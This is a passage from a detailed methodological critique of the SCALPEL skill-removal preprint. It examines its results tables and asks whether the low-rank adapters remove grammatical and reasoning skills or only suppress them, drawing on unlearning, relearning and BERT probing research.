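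A trained method also needs a control for the training itself. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* repeats its whole selection procedure under a null hypothesis in which the labels within each pair are interchangeable, then compares the real result with the null results. For SCALPEL, the equivalent would be to swap the right and wrong answers in a random half of the training items and train the adapter again. Any fall in test accuracy with this new adapter would come from the training rather than from removing the skill. Passing this control would not show that the location identified with the adapter is the only one or the smallest.

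Research on unlearning, which trains models to lose particular knowledge, has come closer to testing whether location matters when the intervention is trained, with mixed results. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, found that unlearning differed starkly depending on which components they trained. *CLUE* (2025) reports that five methods that first choose where to intervene preserved other abilities better than three that rely on ordinary fine-tuning, although these methods differ in more than location. But Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, concluded from controlled experiments that effective unlearning does not depend on one fixed set of parameters. In *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026), the researchers could accurately identify a structure they had injected into a model, but its location did not predict which intervention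 would work better. Location may well matter for side effects, but good removal with few side effects is not a reliable sign that a method has found the right place.

### Other models, other ranks and fewer penalties

Fu and colleagues also removed common-sense reasoning from models of six families:

| Model | Change in accuracy | Change in perplexity | Change in overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
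| Ministral-8B | −0.38 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.36 | +0.17 | −0.03 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | −0.28 | +0.15 | +0.01 |
| GLM-4-9B | −0.15 | +0.25 | 0.00 |
| Gemma3-2B | −0.13 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-4B | −0.10 | +0.11 | 0.00 |

The side effects are small in every model, which is encouraging because the method was developed on one of the smallest. The amount of skill removed varies almost fourfold, with no clear relation to model size. Fu and colleagues write that the penalties did not need tuning for each architecture, so Qwen3 and Gemma3 may have lost little because the settings suited Llama better. Without the starting accuracies, we also can't tell how much skill each model had to lose. The experiment includes none of the eight baselines, so it doesn't show whether SCALPEL still outperforms them on other models.

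The experiment with different ranks used the original five tasks. These are the accuracy drops, with the averages added here:

| Rank | Translation | Common sense | IOI | Moral reasoning | Analogical reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| 8 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.18 |

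Fu and colleagues prefer rank 2 as the most stable setting, though they grant that its two directions need not be the only or the smallest cause of a skill. On average, rank 1 did just as well. The oddest result is for common sense, where the drop is about eight test items at rank 2 and about one at each of the other ranks. If common sense occupied two directions, one would expect rank 4 to capture them too, so the drop at rank 2 looks more like a quirk of training than a property of the skill.

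Perplexity changed by no more than 0.22 at any rank, and the small decreases are probably noise. Fu and colleagues single out rank 8 for improving the model's language, because perplexity fell slightly on translation and analogical reasoning, but it also fell by similar amounts on two tasks at rank 2.

Fu and colleagues tested SCALPEL's penalties by leaving out one at a time on the translation task. The overall scores in their chart stayed between about 0.48 and 0.50, even without text regularization, the penalty on ordinary text. The test is less informative than it could have been because they did not report perplexity, the measure this penalty should protect most directly. Judging by the overall scores, the model seems to have kept its other abilities nearly as well without the penalty, perhaps because training was short and the changes to the weights were small. If so, SCALPEL's selectivity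 comes more from training on the target items than from the terms meant to preserve everything else.

### The spread across 24 tasks

The appendix covers all 24 tasks, each with its own adapter, and its results are less tidy. Mean accuracy on the target tasks fell from 67.5% to 41.6%. Mean perplexity rose from 11.12 to 13.90, and the mean overall score fell from 0.497 to 0.472. The means conceal very different outcomes:

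| Target task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Perplexity after | Overall score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical computation | 100.0% | 0.0% | 11.11 | 0.516 |
| Moral reasoning | 94.4% | 19.4% | 11.21 | 0.480 |
| Translation | 82.5% | 57.5% | 11.05 | 0.513 |
| Spatial reasoning | 72.5% | 75.0% | 11.04 | 0.519 |
| Common-sense reasoning | 94.9% | 56.4% | 12.42 | 0.379 |
| Classification | 76.9% | 74.4% | 11.30 | 0.434 |
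| Language understanding | 100.0% | 96.7% | 13.55 | 0.477 |
| Dialogue | 82.5% | 0.0% | 13.56 | 0.413 |
| Memory and context | 75.0% | 41.7% | 18.01 | 0.422 |
| Language generation | 100.0% | 77.8% | 50.60 | 0.415 |

Translation fell by 25 points with no rise in perplexity, which is the result the method is meant to produce. Mathematical computation fell further, to a score far below guessing, also with no rise in perplexity. Language understanding lost only 3.3 points of accuracy, about as little as classification, yet perplexity rose by 2.43. Language generation lost 22 points, and perplexity more than quadrupled. The language generation adapter alone accounts for over half of the rise in mean perplexity; without it, the mean after training would be about 12.3.

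The overall score shows damage that perplexity does not. The adapter for common-sense reasoning lowered the score by 0.118, the largest fall among the 24 adapters. Losing the target task completely would lower it by about 0.04 at most, so at least about two-thirds of the fall must come from other tasks. The adapter for classification had a worse trade-off between removing the target skill and preserving the others, lowering accuracy on its target by only 2.6 points and the overall score by 0.063.

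Fu and colleagues attribute the poor results on dialogue and language generation to over-removal. They argue that skills involving a lot of generation rely on broad, shared circuitry, which makes them harder to isolate. This is plausible, since any skill that consists largely of continuing text sensibly must overlap with the prediction that perplexity measures. But the results don't fit the explanation neatly, because perplexity rose by only 0.62 for summarization and 0.89 for creative thinking, which are surely generative, and by over 6 points for reading comprehension and for memory and context. The explanation also needs evidence of shared circuitry beyond the side effects it is supposed to explain.

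A simpler explanation for some of the damage is that the tuning rule did not include perplexity. A setting could be selected even if it ruined the model's prediction of ordinary text, as long as enough of its short answers still matched. *CrispEdit* describes the general problem of edits that meet their own target measure while corrupting the model's broader capabilities. It makes preserving those capabilities an explicit constraint and restricts edits to directions in which the loss on them changes little. Even a simple ceiling on perplexity during tuning would have excluded the reported adapter for language generation. If no setting under that ceiling could remove the skill, that would be better evidence for shared circuitry.

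### One task, several results

Fu and colleagues report three different drops in common-sense reasoning for Llama-3.2-1B in three tables of the preprint. The drop is 0.21 in the main comparison, 0.36 in the comparison of model families and 0.385 in the appendix. The side effects also differ, with perplexity rising by about 0.1, 0.17 and 1.30 respectively. The preprint does not explain these differences.

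The limit of ten components may account for the lowest figure, if it applied only to the main comparison. But the other tasks that appear in both places do not all move in the same direction:

| Task | Drop in the main comparison | Drop in the appendix |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | 0.20 | 0.250 |
| Common sense | 0.21 | 0.385 |
| Moral reasoning | 0.28 | 0.750 |
| Analogical reasoning | 0.20 | 0.045 |

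More freedom to change the model could explain why the drop for moral reasoning almost tripled, but not why the drop for analogical reasoning shrank by more than three quarters. The appendix also lists a different model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a version trained to follow instructions. But its starting perplexity and overall score match those of the plain version in the main text, so one of the labels may be wrong.

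The results depend heavily on details that the preprint leaves out. It reports no error bars or repeated training runs. For analogical reasoning, the published drops range from 0.045 to 0.34, depending on the table and the rank. With this much variation on one task, the small leads over the baselines and the differences between ranks can't support any conclusion about skills without repeated runs.

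### The missing accuracies for grammar

Fu and colleagues trained adapters on the 67 BLiMP grammar sets and used them to draw conclusions about morphology, syntax and semantics. However, the first version of the preprint does not give the accuracy before and after training for any set, or the perplexity for any of these adapters.

Training an adapter to remove a skill does not always work. Five of the 24 adapters in the appendix either lowered accuracy by less than 5 points or, for spatial reasoning, raised it. Each of those five still has a size in every layer, so one could draw a layer profile from it just as one could from an adapter that worked. Some of the 67 grammar adapters may also have removed very little. On some contrasts the original model may have had little skill to remove, as Warstadt and colleagues found for older models on certain questions with "what" and "who".

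The most useful missing result would be a table of the model's accuracy on every BLiMP set with each grammar adapter applied, 4,489 figures in all. BLiMP has six sets for subject-verb agreement. An adapter trained on one of them should lower accuracy on the other five if it removes agreement in general, but not if it has only learned the features of one template. The table would also show any damage to related skills, such as making "these" agree with "cabinets", which likewise depends on telling singular from plural. Fu and colleagues already have the adapters and the test sentences, so making the table would require no further training.

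## Does the model lose the skill or only stop showing it on the test?

An adapter that lowers forced-choice accuracy has changed which of two options the model assigns higher probability to on some of the test items. This would happen if the model lost the skill, but several changes that leave the skill in place could also cause it. We can't distinguish these cases from accuracy alone, but we can with a few easy measurements.

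### Four ways to fail the same test

Suppose that after "The keys to the cabinet" the original model gives "are" a probability of 0.60 and "is" a probability of 0.10. Training could lower its score in four ways:

| Outcome | "are" and "is" after training | Measurement that identifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | 0.35 and 0.35 | The log-probability gap is near zero on every item |
| Reversal | 0.10 and 0.60 | Accuracy is far below 50% for singular and plural subjects alike |
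| Joint decline | 0.0002 and 0.0002 | The sum of the two probabilities collapses |
| Format-bound change | 0.35 and 0.35 in test sentences, 0.60 and 0.10 elsewhere | The original preference survives in ordinary text |

Fu and colleagues describe the model as "equally confused" between the answers, which would mean it has no preference, but an accuracy of 50% doesn't establish that. An adapter might make plural verbs less probable everywhere, so that the model passes every item with a singular subject and fails every item with a plural one. On a test with equal numbers of each, it would score 50% despite having a strong preference on every item. The average size of the gap between the two answers' probabilities, ignoring its sign, would be near zero for a model with no preference and large for this one.

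A score far below 50% needs a similar check, because the same shortcut can produce it when most items have the same right answer. Researchers can rule this out by scoring singular and plural subjects separately. If the model gets both wrong on varied sentences, it is almost certainly using the subject's number to choose the opposite verb form.

In a joint decline, the model continues with some other word instead of either answer. The gap can then take any value, so a joint decline can occur together with indifference or reversal. For whole sentences, the equivalent check is whether the grammatical sentence has become much less probable.

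Detecting a change that is limited to one test format requires new test material. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* shows how much the format can matter for facts. After one erasure method, Llama-3.1-8B answered 10.7% of open questions about the erased subjects correctly, down from 67.1%. On four-option multiple-choice questions, where guessing gives 25%, it still scored 43.8%, down from 84.4%. The model could recognise many answers that it no longer produced. SCALPEL could produce the opposite pattern, because it trains directly on the comparison between two options and may affect free writing less.

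### The low scores in SCALPEL's appendix

Of the 24 adapters in the preprint's appendix, only three left accuracy on the target task within five points of 50%. Thirteen left it below 50%, and four of those left it at exactly 0%.

Accuracy on moral reasoning fell from 94.4% to 19.4%, which would match a drop from 34 correct answers out of 36 to 7. With 36 items, a guessing model would score this low about once in 6,400 tests. Accuracy on mathematical computation fell from 100% to 0%. If that test had only 20 items, a guessing model would get them all wrong about once in a million tests. So neither model is guessing if these are forced-choice scores, which is how the main text defines target accuracy. Reversing every choice would give 80.6% on moral reasoning and 100% on mathematics.

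A bias towards the word "no" may explain the score on the moral items more simply than reversed moral judgement does. Many of the items are yes-or-no questions, such as "Is it wrong to steal?", and "yes" is the right answer to four of the five that Fu and colleagues print. If "yes" were the right answer to 29 of the 36 test items, a model that always preferred "no" would score exactly 19.4%, whether or not it could still tell right from wrong. Separate accuracies for the "yes" and "no" items would show whether the model has this bias.

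The same problem affects the logical reasoning score, which fell from 93.9% to 51.5% and looks most like indifference. The printed items mix yes-or-no questions with others, such as completing the pattern 2, 4, 6, 8. An adapter that reversed the yes-or-no answers and left the others alone could also bring the score close to 50%. A bias towards one word can't easily explain the 0% on mathematics, where the right answer presumably varies from item to item, but the adapter might still have learned some regularity in how the wrong answers were written.

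All of this assumes that the appendix reports forced-choice accuracy, which some of the unmodified model's scores make doubtful. It scored 12.2% on multimodal understanding, 19.4% on metacognition and 26.0% on counterfactual reasoning. The first figure is consistent with 5 correct items out of 41, and a guessing model would score that low less than once in two million tests. If these are forced-choice scores, the unmodified model must have systematically preferred the answers marked wrong. This could happen if those answers are more predictable words. In a counterfactual question, for example, the right answer contradicts what is normally true.

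The low scores in the appendix would be less surprising if they measured how often the model wrote the expected answer, since it would almost never do so by luck. But Fu and colleagues measure written answers separately, in the overall capability score. The unmodified model averages 49.7% on that score and 67.5% on accuracy across the same 24 tasks, so the two columns probably report different things. A clear definition of accuracy would matter here because a score of 0% is an ordinary failure on a test of written answers, but on a forced-choice test it means the model picked the wrong answer every time.

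A fall from 12.2% to 0% on multimodal understanding is poor evidence that a skill was removed, because the model had shown little or no skill on that test before.

The overall capability score also raises the possibility that the change in mathematics was limited to the test's format. If the model had originally answered every written mathematics question correctly, losing that ability completely would have lowered the score by about 0.04. The score rose by 0.019, so the other 23 tasks would have had to improve by more than six points on average. It seems more likely that the model still answered many written mathematics questions correctly while failing every comparison in the test. However, the preprint does not include the starting score on written mathematics, and if that score was very low, the model had little ability to lose.

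The individual examples suggest that the outcome varied by task. After training, the probabilities of the right and wrong answers differed by 0.000 on three of the four translation and analogy prompts and by 0.001 on the fourth. If both probabilities were still around 0.3, a difference that rounds to 0.000 would require them to match to within about one part in 600. There is no reason to expect training on a signed gap to stop at such a close match, especially on three prompts out of four. A more natural explanation is that both probabilities fell to near zero. On the IOI prompt about Diego and Estelle, the wrong name led by 0.224, so its probability was at least that high, which suggests that the model's preference reversed.

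Publishing both probabilities for each item would resolve most of these questions, and the existing adapters are enough to calculate them.

### Ordinary text needs grammar

An adapter that really removed subject-verb agreement should raise the model's perplexity on English Wikipedia articles by a predictable amount, because those articles are full of verbs that agree with their subjects. In contrast, a model can lose the ability to translate "sun" into German without becoming noticeably worse at predicting the articles.

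Suppose, purely for illustration, that 3% of the tokens in a text are verbs whose form depends on the subject's number. If each loses some prediction quality and nothing else changes, then

new perplexity = 11.12 × exp(0.03 × added loss per verb)

where 11.12 is the unmodified model's perplexity in the appendix. A model that had given nearly all the probability to the right form and became indifferent would now give it half. The added loss is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural. The other outcomes would cost more or nothing at all:

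| Outcome in ordinary text | Probability of the right verb form | Added loss per verb | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference | Falls to a half | 0.69 | 11.35 |
| Reversal | Falls to a tenth | 2.30 | 11.92 |
| Joint decline | Falls to a thousandth | 6.91 | 13.68 |
| Format-bound change | Stays the same | 0 | 11.12 |

On these assumptions, cleanly removing agreement must raise perplexity. If accuracy on the BLiMP agreement items fell to 50% and perplexity rose by only 0.02, the model would be giving the correct and incorrect verb forms equal probability for fewer than a tenth of the verbs in ordinary text. The most likely explanation would be that the adapter acts mainly on sentences like those in the benchmark, which text regularization encourages. For a common grammatical skill, unchanged perplexity is therefore a warning sign, although Fu and colleagues treat it as a mark of success.

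Many BLiMP contrasts are too rare for this argument to apply. If a construction decides one token in 10,000, giving the right and wrong forms equal probability would raise perplexity by less than 0.001. An adapter could remove the model's ability to predict where "ever" can occur without visibly changing perplexity, so unchanged perplexity can't show whether such a skill is gone. The argument is strongest for agreement between subjects and verbs, or between words like "these" and their nouns.

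Even for subject-verb agreement, a small rise in perplexity doesn't prove that the change is limited to the test's format. Many verbs in ordinary text come right after their subject, as in "The keys are", and a model may handle these from familiar word pairs alone. An adapter might leave these easy cases intact but remove the ability to find the subject across an intervening noun. The model would then have lost part of the skill, but perplexity would rise less than if it had lost all of it.

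Perplexity is too coarse to separate these explanations, but researchers could make minimal pairs from ordinary text. They would switch verbs in Wikipedia sentences between singular and plural, then check how often the model assigns the original sentence a higher probability. They could separately score sentences with and without a noun between the subject and the verb. If accuracy stayed high on both kinds but collapsed on BLiMP, the adapter would have changed performance on the test and left the skill largely intact. The same method works for rare constructions if the collection of text is large enough.

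### Thin changes over intact skills

A model could pass all these checks and still contain most of the computation behind the skill. It might give "are" and "is" equal probability in every kind of sentence, while its middle layers still computed whether the subject was singular or plural and carried that information to the verb. Measurements of the model's output can't distinguish this kind of suppression from removal.

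A model trained with a low-rank adapter may keep the skill and only stop showing it on the test. The original weights stay frozen, so deleting the adapter restores the skill exactly. Even with the adapter in place, the model may still perform the computation behind the skill, because the adapter could suppress the skill by cancelling the result.

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) gave early evidence that fine-tuning often adds a small transformation on top of an existing ability, which they call a wrapper. They trained small transformers to count how often a given letter occurred in a string, then fine-tuned them to count a different letter. In some of the fine-tuning data, the letter b always occurred exactly once more than the letter a, so a model that could already count a's could get the right answer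 by adding one to that count.

Fine-tuning can leave an old skill intact beneath a "wrapper", a small learned change that hides it. In models fine-tuned to count something new with a small learning rate, switching off just 5 to 15 neurons restored much of the old counting ability and damaged the new one. Probes could also still recover the old count from the model's activations. A larger learning rate changed the computation more deeply in some conditions, so fine-tuning often produces wrappers, but not always. SCALPEL trains briefly with a small learning rate, so it quite plausibly produces something like a wrapper.

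Jain and colleagues also worked with models trained to write simple children's stories. They fine-tuned these models to stop writing stories with a plot twist, then trained them to write twists again. Their control was a model that had never seen a twist in its original training. Some of the fine-tuned models still wrote many twists at the start, so the fairest comparison is with the two that began at the same level as the control:

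| Model | Stories with a twist at the start | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, larger learning rate | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Fine-tuned, smaller learning rate | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Never trained on twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

Both fine-tuned models recovered faster than the control learned. But the percentages are consistent with samples of only 16 stories, so the difference after 30 steps may be just two to four stories. A relearning test needs this control because any capable model can learn a new skill with enough training. Recovery is therefore evidence of suppression only if it is faster than first-time learning.

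### Relearning a language

The clearest recent evidence about language skills comes from Lee, Foote and colleagues' *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025). They trained a 100-million-parameter model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a second model of the same design on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to reproduce the English-only model's output probabilities on both languages, until the two behaved almost identically. When they trained both models on Korean for 500 steps, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster.

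As a further control, Lee and colleagues trained a model with random starting weights to match the same English-only outputs. It learned Korean about as fast as the English-only model. All three models had nearly the same outputs, so the bilingual model's advantage must have come from what remained in its weights. The researchers found the same pattern when they removed multiplication and division from a model that could also add and subtract.

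This result limits what we can conclude from any measurement of SCALPEL's outputs. The formerly bilingual model would have passed every check in the first table, because it behaved like a model that had never learned Korean. Lee and colleagues also trained a model towards equal probabilities for all tokens on the unwanted text, a very strong form of indifference, and that model relearned quickly too.

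A model can keep traces of a skill without keeping the whole skill. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) trained speech recognition models on one language and then switched them abruptly to another, to simulate the experience of children adopted from abroad. After 4,000 training steps on French, a model's accuracy on German had fallen to 25.9%. It scored almost the same, 25.4%, when the researchers shuffled its audio input, so it was hardly using the German sounds any more.

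Models relearned their first language 14% faster than models that had never heard it before could learn it. This advantage disappeared when Plantinga and colleagues replaced the earliest layers with those of a model that had never heard the language. In probes and comparisons of activations, traces of the first language also appeared mainly in the first four of 12 layers, below the layers that best distinguish speech sounds. A model that started with German had probably lost most of it but kept some of the basic acoustic processing it had learned. The 14% gain is modest, and relearning speed is better read as a sign of how much of a skill remains than as proof that the skill was suppressed or removed.

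The control models that started with English before French also kept features useful for German, because English and German are related. Models that had previously learned German relearned it faster than these controls too, so Plantinga and colleagues could attribute part of the advantage to German itself.

### Relearning facts

Most relearning tests concern factual knowledge. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues, 2025) introduced PISCES, a method for erasing what a model knows about a subject such as Harry Potter. PISCES uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's vectors into many simpler features, to identify features that promote words related to the subject. It then edits the MLP weights to reverse those features' contribution.

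The researchers compared PISCES with four other methods on 11 subjects. ELM, the adapter method of Gandikota and colleagues, is the closest relative of SCALPEL among them. RMU trains the model to produce misdirected activations on text about the subject, and MEMIT and AlphaEdit change the weights directly to edit individual facts. For the relearning test, the researchers fine-tuned each edited model on text about the subject from which they had removed the answers to the test questions. All figures in the table are percentages of the original model's accuracy:

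| Model and method | Target subject after erasure | Similar subjects after erasure | Target subject after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B: PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 51.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B: ELM | 15.0 | 53.9 | 85.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B: RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 79.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B: MEMIT | 16.1 | 38.0 | 52.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B: AlphaEdit | 24.5 | 40.1 | 79.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B: PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 65.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B: ELM | 21.2 | 71.1 | 103.1 |
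| Llama-3.1-8B: RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 93.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B: MEMIT | 24.5 | 58.7 | 100.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B: AlphaEdit | 73.6 | 77.2 | 102.3 |

ELM's adapters cut Llama's accuracy to about a fifth of its original level, but fine-tuning fully restored it. Since the fine-tuning text didn't contain the answers, the model must have kept most of them. Gandikota and colleagues report that ELM is robust to adversarial attacks. The two results can both be true, because fine-tuning changes the model's weights and so may recover knowledge that a prompt can't draw out.

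Both models recovered less accuracy after PISCES than after ELM, though Llama still returned to about two-thirds of its original accuracy after PISCES. Low recovery doesn't always mean that the removal was precise. Gemma recovered as little after MEMIT as after PISCES, but MEMIT had also destroyed most of its knowledge of similar subjects. A relearning score should therefore be read alongside a measure of side effects.

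*Don't Forget Your Embeddings* found that erased facts return partly because the token embeddings, the vectors with which the model first represents each token, still contain features of the subject. RMU lowered Llama's accuracy on four-option multiple-choice questions from 84.4% to 22.8%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. Fine-tuning on a few paragraphs about the subject then raised it to 70%. When the researchers also removed the subject's features from the embeddings, accuracy recovered only to 47%. With their best combination of methods, it recovered from 29% to 35%.

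SCALPEL's adapters don't change the token embeddings either. The embeddings of "key" and "keys" probably already encode which is singular and which is plural. If so, that information remains available for relearning the skill, whatever the adapter does in later layers.

How much a model recovers also depends on the text used to retrain it. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), text that resembled the erased passages in sentence structure restored the forgotten information almost fully after about 24 steps, while text that resembled the test questions was much less effective. A model that recovers little may therefore have been retrained on the wrong text, so a convincing claim of removal should hold across several kinds of text.

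### Testing a grammatical skill for suppression

A second way to check whether a model has lost a skill is to probe its internal activations. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) trained an image classifier to forget the class "airplane". The classifier's accuracy on airplanes soon dropped to zero, but a simple probe could still identify them from its activations almost as well as before. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) likewise reports methods that reduced accuracy on forgotten images to 0% but whose effects were fully reversible. Both results concern image classes, so they apply to language skills only by analogy, but they show that a score of 0% does not establish that a model has lost an ability.

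Fu and colleagues report neither probes nor relearning tests, and both would need to be adapted for grammar. Finding the number of the noun "keys" with a probe would not show that the model can still make verbs agree with their subjects, because the model needs the same information to choose between "this" and "these" or between "it" and "they". A more relevant test would be whether a probe can recover the subject's number at the point where the model predicts the verb, in sentences where a noun of the other number comes between them. Even then, the model may encode the subject's number for some other purpose.

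Researchers could test relearning by merging the adapter into the model's weights, fine-tuning the merged model on ordinary sentences with correct agreement, and measuring how many steps it takes to recover on BLiMP. Fine-tuning on BLiMP sentences would be a mistake, since the model might only relearn the templates. Recovery would probably be fast, because SCALPEL changes each weight so little that a short training run could undo it.

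A relearning test needs a control model that never learned agreement. Ordinary English models all learn it, so researchers would have to train the control on text in which they had made each verb singular or plural at random. That is feasible for a small model but expensive for one the size of Llama-3.2-1B. A cheaper option is to teach the unmodified model an artificial agreement rule that English lacks and count the training steps it needs. If the ablated model relearned English agreement in far fewer steps, the adapter would have suppressed the skill and left much of it in the weights.

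## What do the adapters show about which layers handle grammar and meaning?

Fu and colleagues compared the adapters for their 24 general tasks and the 67 BLiMP sets to draw conclusions about how Llama-3.2-1B organises language. These conclusions rest on the assumptions that an adapter's weights are largest where the skill sits and that related skills produce similar weights. They could hold even if the adapters erased nothing, because an adapter could suppress a skill where the model computes it.

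### Layer profiles and task similarity

For the layer profile, Fu and colleagues calculate the Frobenius norm of BA for each adapted matrix, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries:

‖BA‖ = √(sum of all (BA)ᵢⱼ²)

They combine the norms of each layer's seven matrices into one score and find the layer where a task's score peaks. They reason that a layer with a high score needs a larger change to remove the skill, and so encodes it more strongly.

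To compare tasks, they flatten each adapter's weights into a list of numbers and compute the Pearson correlation between each pair of lists. A correlation of 1 means the numbers in the two lists rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means no linear relation. They then use multidimensional scaling to chart the tasks so that highly correlated ones lie close together, as far as two dimensions allow.

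On BLiMP, the morphological sets peak in the earliest layers and the syntactic sets in later ones. The semantic sets, and those that involve both syntax and semantics, peak at various layers throughout the model. Among the general tasks, basic language tasks peak in early to middle layers, complex reasoning in middle to late layers, and creative tasks latest. On the similarity chart, grammar sets from the same category lie near each other, and language and communication tasks lie apart from reasoning tasks.

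The preprint's results section places syntax in "later layers", but its conclusion places it in "middle layers". The peaks appear only in a chart, so the two phrases may be loose descriptions of the same data. In a 16-layer model, a peak at layer 10 might fit either. But if syntax peaks late, it peaks at about the same depth as complex reasoning, which largely removes the progression from grammar to reasoning that the conclusion describes.

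The finding for semantics is ambiguous in another way. The peaks could be scattered across the model because each semantic skill has a clear location in a different layer, or because each skill's profile is almost flat, so that the highest of its 16 scores could fall in any layer by chance. Only a flat profile would mean that a single semantic skill involves every layer. The full profiles would show which explanation is right. If a task's scores ran from 1.00 to 1.02, its peak would be meaningless, and retraining the adapter from a different random start would probably move it.

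### The order of layers in BERT

Fu and colleagues note that their peaks fit theories of hierarchical language processing and treat this as validation of the method. The best-known evidence for such a hierarchy in transformers comes from BERT, but it is weaker than its reputation.

Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, tested BERT on eight tasks that older language software handled as separate steps. For each task, they trained a probe on a weighted mix of the activations from all of BERT's layers, learning the weights along with the probe. They also trained a series of probes, each with access to one more layer than the last, and measured how much each added layer improved the score. They then averaged the layer numbers, weighted by these gains, to get the task's "expected layer".

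In the 24-layer version of BERT, parts of speech came earliest, followed by phrases, grammatical relations between words, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). Syntactic information tended to be concentrated in a few layers, while semantic information was spread across most of the network. This resembles the pattern in SCALPEL.

The two measures gave different depths, however. The largest gains mostly came in layers 1 to 7, but the highest mixing weights were in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues thought the probes could use shallow cues to label many easy cases in early layers. Individual sentences could also depart from the general order. In a sentence about a baseball player who "smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled "toronto" as a city. They changed the label to a team only in later layers, after labelling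 "toronto" as the thing the player smoked.

*Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* (Niu, Lu and Penn, 2022) tested the claimed order statistically. The order of the tasks in the pipeline had a correlation of 0.93 with the expected layers but only 0.32 with the mixing weights, and with eight tasks a correlation of 0.32 could easily be chance. Niu and colleagues also objected to the expected layer as a measure, because it depends on how evenly a task's gains are spread as well as how deep they are. A task whose gains are equal across 24 layers has an expected layer of 12.5, while a task solved mostly in the first few layers has a much lower one. The semantic tasks could therefore seem to come later just because their gains were more even. For all eight tasks, the largest single gain came within the first four layers.

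They called the evidence for a pipeline "at best, inconclusive" and argued that it fits equally well with syntactic and semantic information running in parallel through the layers. They then built a new probe and applied it to the 12-layer BERT on ten tasks, with 20 random seeds. They used Kendall's τ, a rank correlation in which 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation, to measure how well the layers matched the expected order. For the full order, from surface properties such as sentence length through syntax to semantics, τ was 0.503, but it fell to 0.134 without the surface tasks. Surface properties came early, but syntax and semantics were barely separable by layer.

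Naming a single best layer was also unreliable. For six of the ten tasks, the layer the probe weighted most varied across sentences with a standard deviation of more than one layer. For detecting two swapped words, the standard deviation was 2.16 layers with one random seed and 0.78 with another. In an older BERT study that Niu and colleagues re-examined, a probe's accuracy at recognising tense differed by at most 0.3 points between layer 6 and layer 11. Without repeated runs, we can't rule out that SCALPEL's peak layers are just as unreliable.

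More recent evidence puts syntax mostly in the middle layers. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 papers on syntax in transformers, published up to July 2025. The 56 probing studies that reported where syntactic information was easiest to read named the middle layers more often than any other layers. They usually found stronger encoding there but did not rule out other layers, and Graichen and colleagues note that the line between "middle" and "upper" is somewhat subjective. Some studies of models that predict the next word, as Llama does, describe a gradual and overlapping shift from surface cues to sentence structure. But BERT and its variants account for 58% of the results in the review, which makes the review a limited guide to current models.

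The SCALPEL preprint's conclusion agrees with this review better than its results section does. Neither comparison is a strong test, because a probe detects information that can be read from a layer, while an adapter's norm measures how much training changed that layer. The two could peak at different layers even if both measurements were accurate.

Researchers also categorise the same skill differently, which makes their results even harder to compare. Fu and colleagues file subject-verb agreement under morphology because it affects the verb's form. Graichen and colleagues count it as formal syntax, which makes sense because the model has to find the subject before it can choose the verb. The older BERT study classified recognising the subject's number as a semantic task, and Niu and colleagues agreed with a reviewer who questioned this. A finding that morphology comes before syntax may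 therefore distinguish between two skills that other researchers would both call syntax.

### What a large update means

Suppose an adapter can act in two layers, one early and one late, and has to lower the model's preference for grammatical sentences by 10 units. Each unit of norm lowers it by 1 in the early layer and by 2 in the late layer. These two numbers are the layers' sensitivities. If the norms are n₁ and n₂, the adapter must satisfy

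n₁ + 2n₂ = 10

An L2 penalty on the updates pushes training toward the solution with the smallest n₁² + n₂², which is n₁ = 2 and n₂ = 4, with a penalty of 20. Using only the late layer would give a penalty of 25, and using only the early layer would give 100. In general, each layer's norm is proportional to its sensitivity.

The late layer gets the larger norm because a given change has more effect there. This is almost the reverse of the argument that a layer with a high score needs a larger change. The calculation also doesn't depend on where the model works out whether the subject is singular or plural. The profile would peak in the late layer even if the early layer did this and the late layer only turned the result into a preference for "is" or "are".

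A high norm is still some evidence that changing a layer changes the behaviour. If no change to the layer could affect the test, its sensitivity would be zero and this kind of training would not update it. But a high norm doesn't establish the stronger claim that the model needs the layer for the skill.

The profile also depends on what else the training penalises. All the solutions below achieve the same effect in the same imaginary model:

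| How training distributes the change | Norm in the early layer | Norm in the late layer |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest sum of squared norms | 2 | 4 |
| Smallest sum of norms | 0 | 5 |
| Smallest sum of squared norms, with the late layer's counted four times | 5 | 2.5 |
| Equal norms in both layers | 3.3 | 3.3 |

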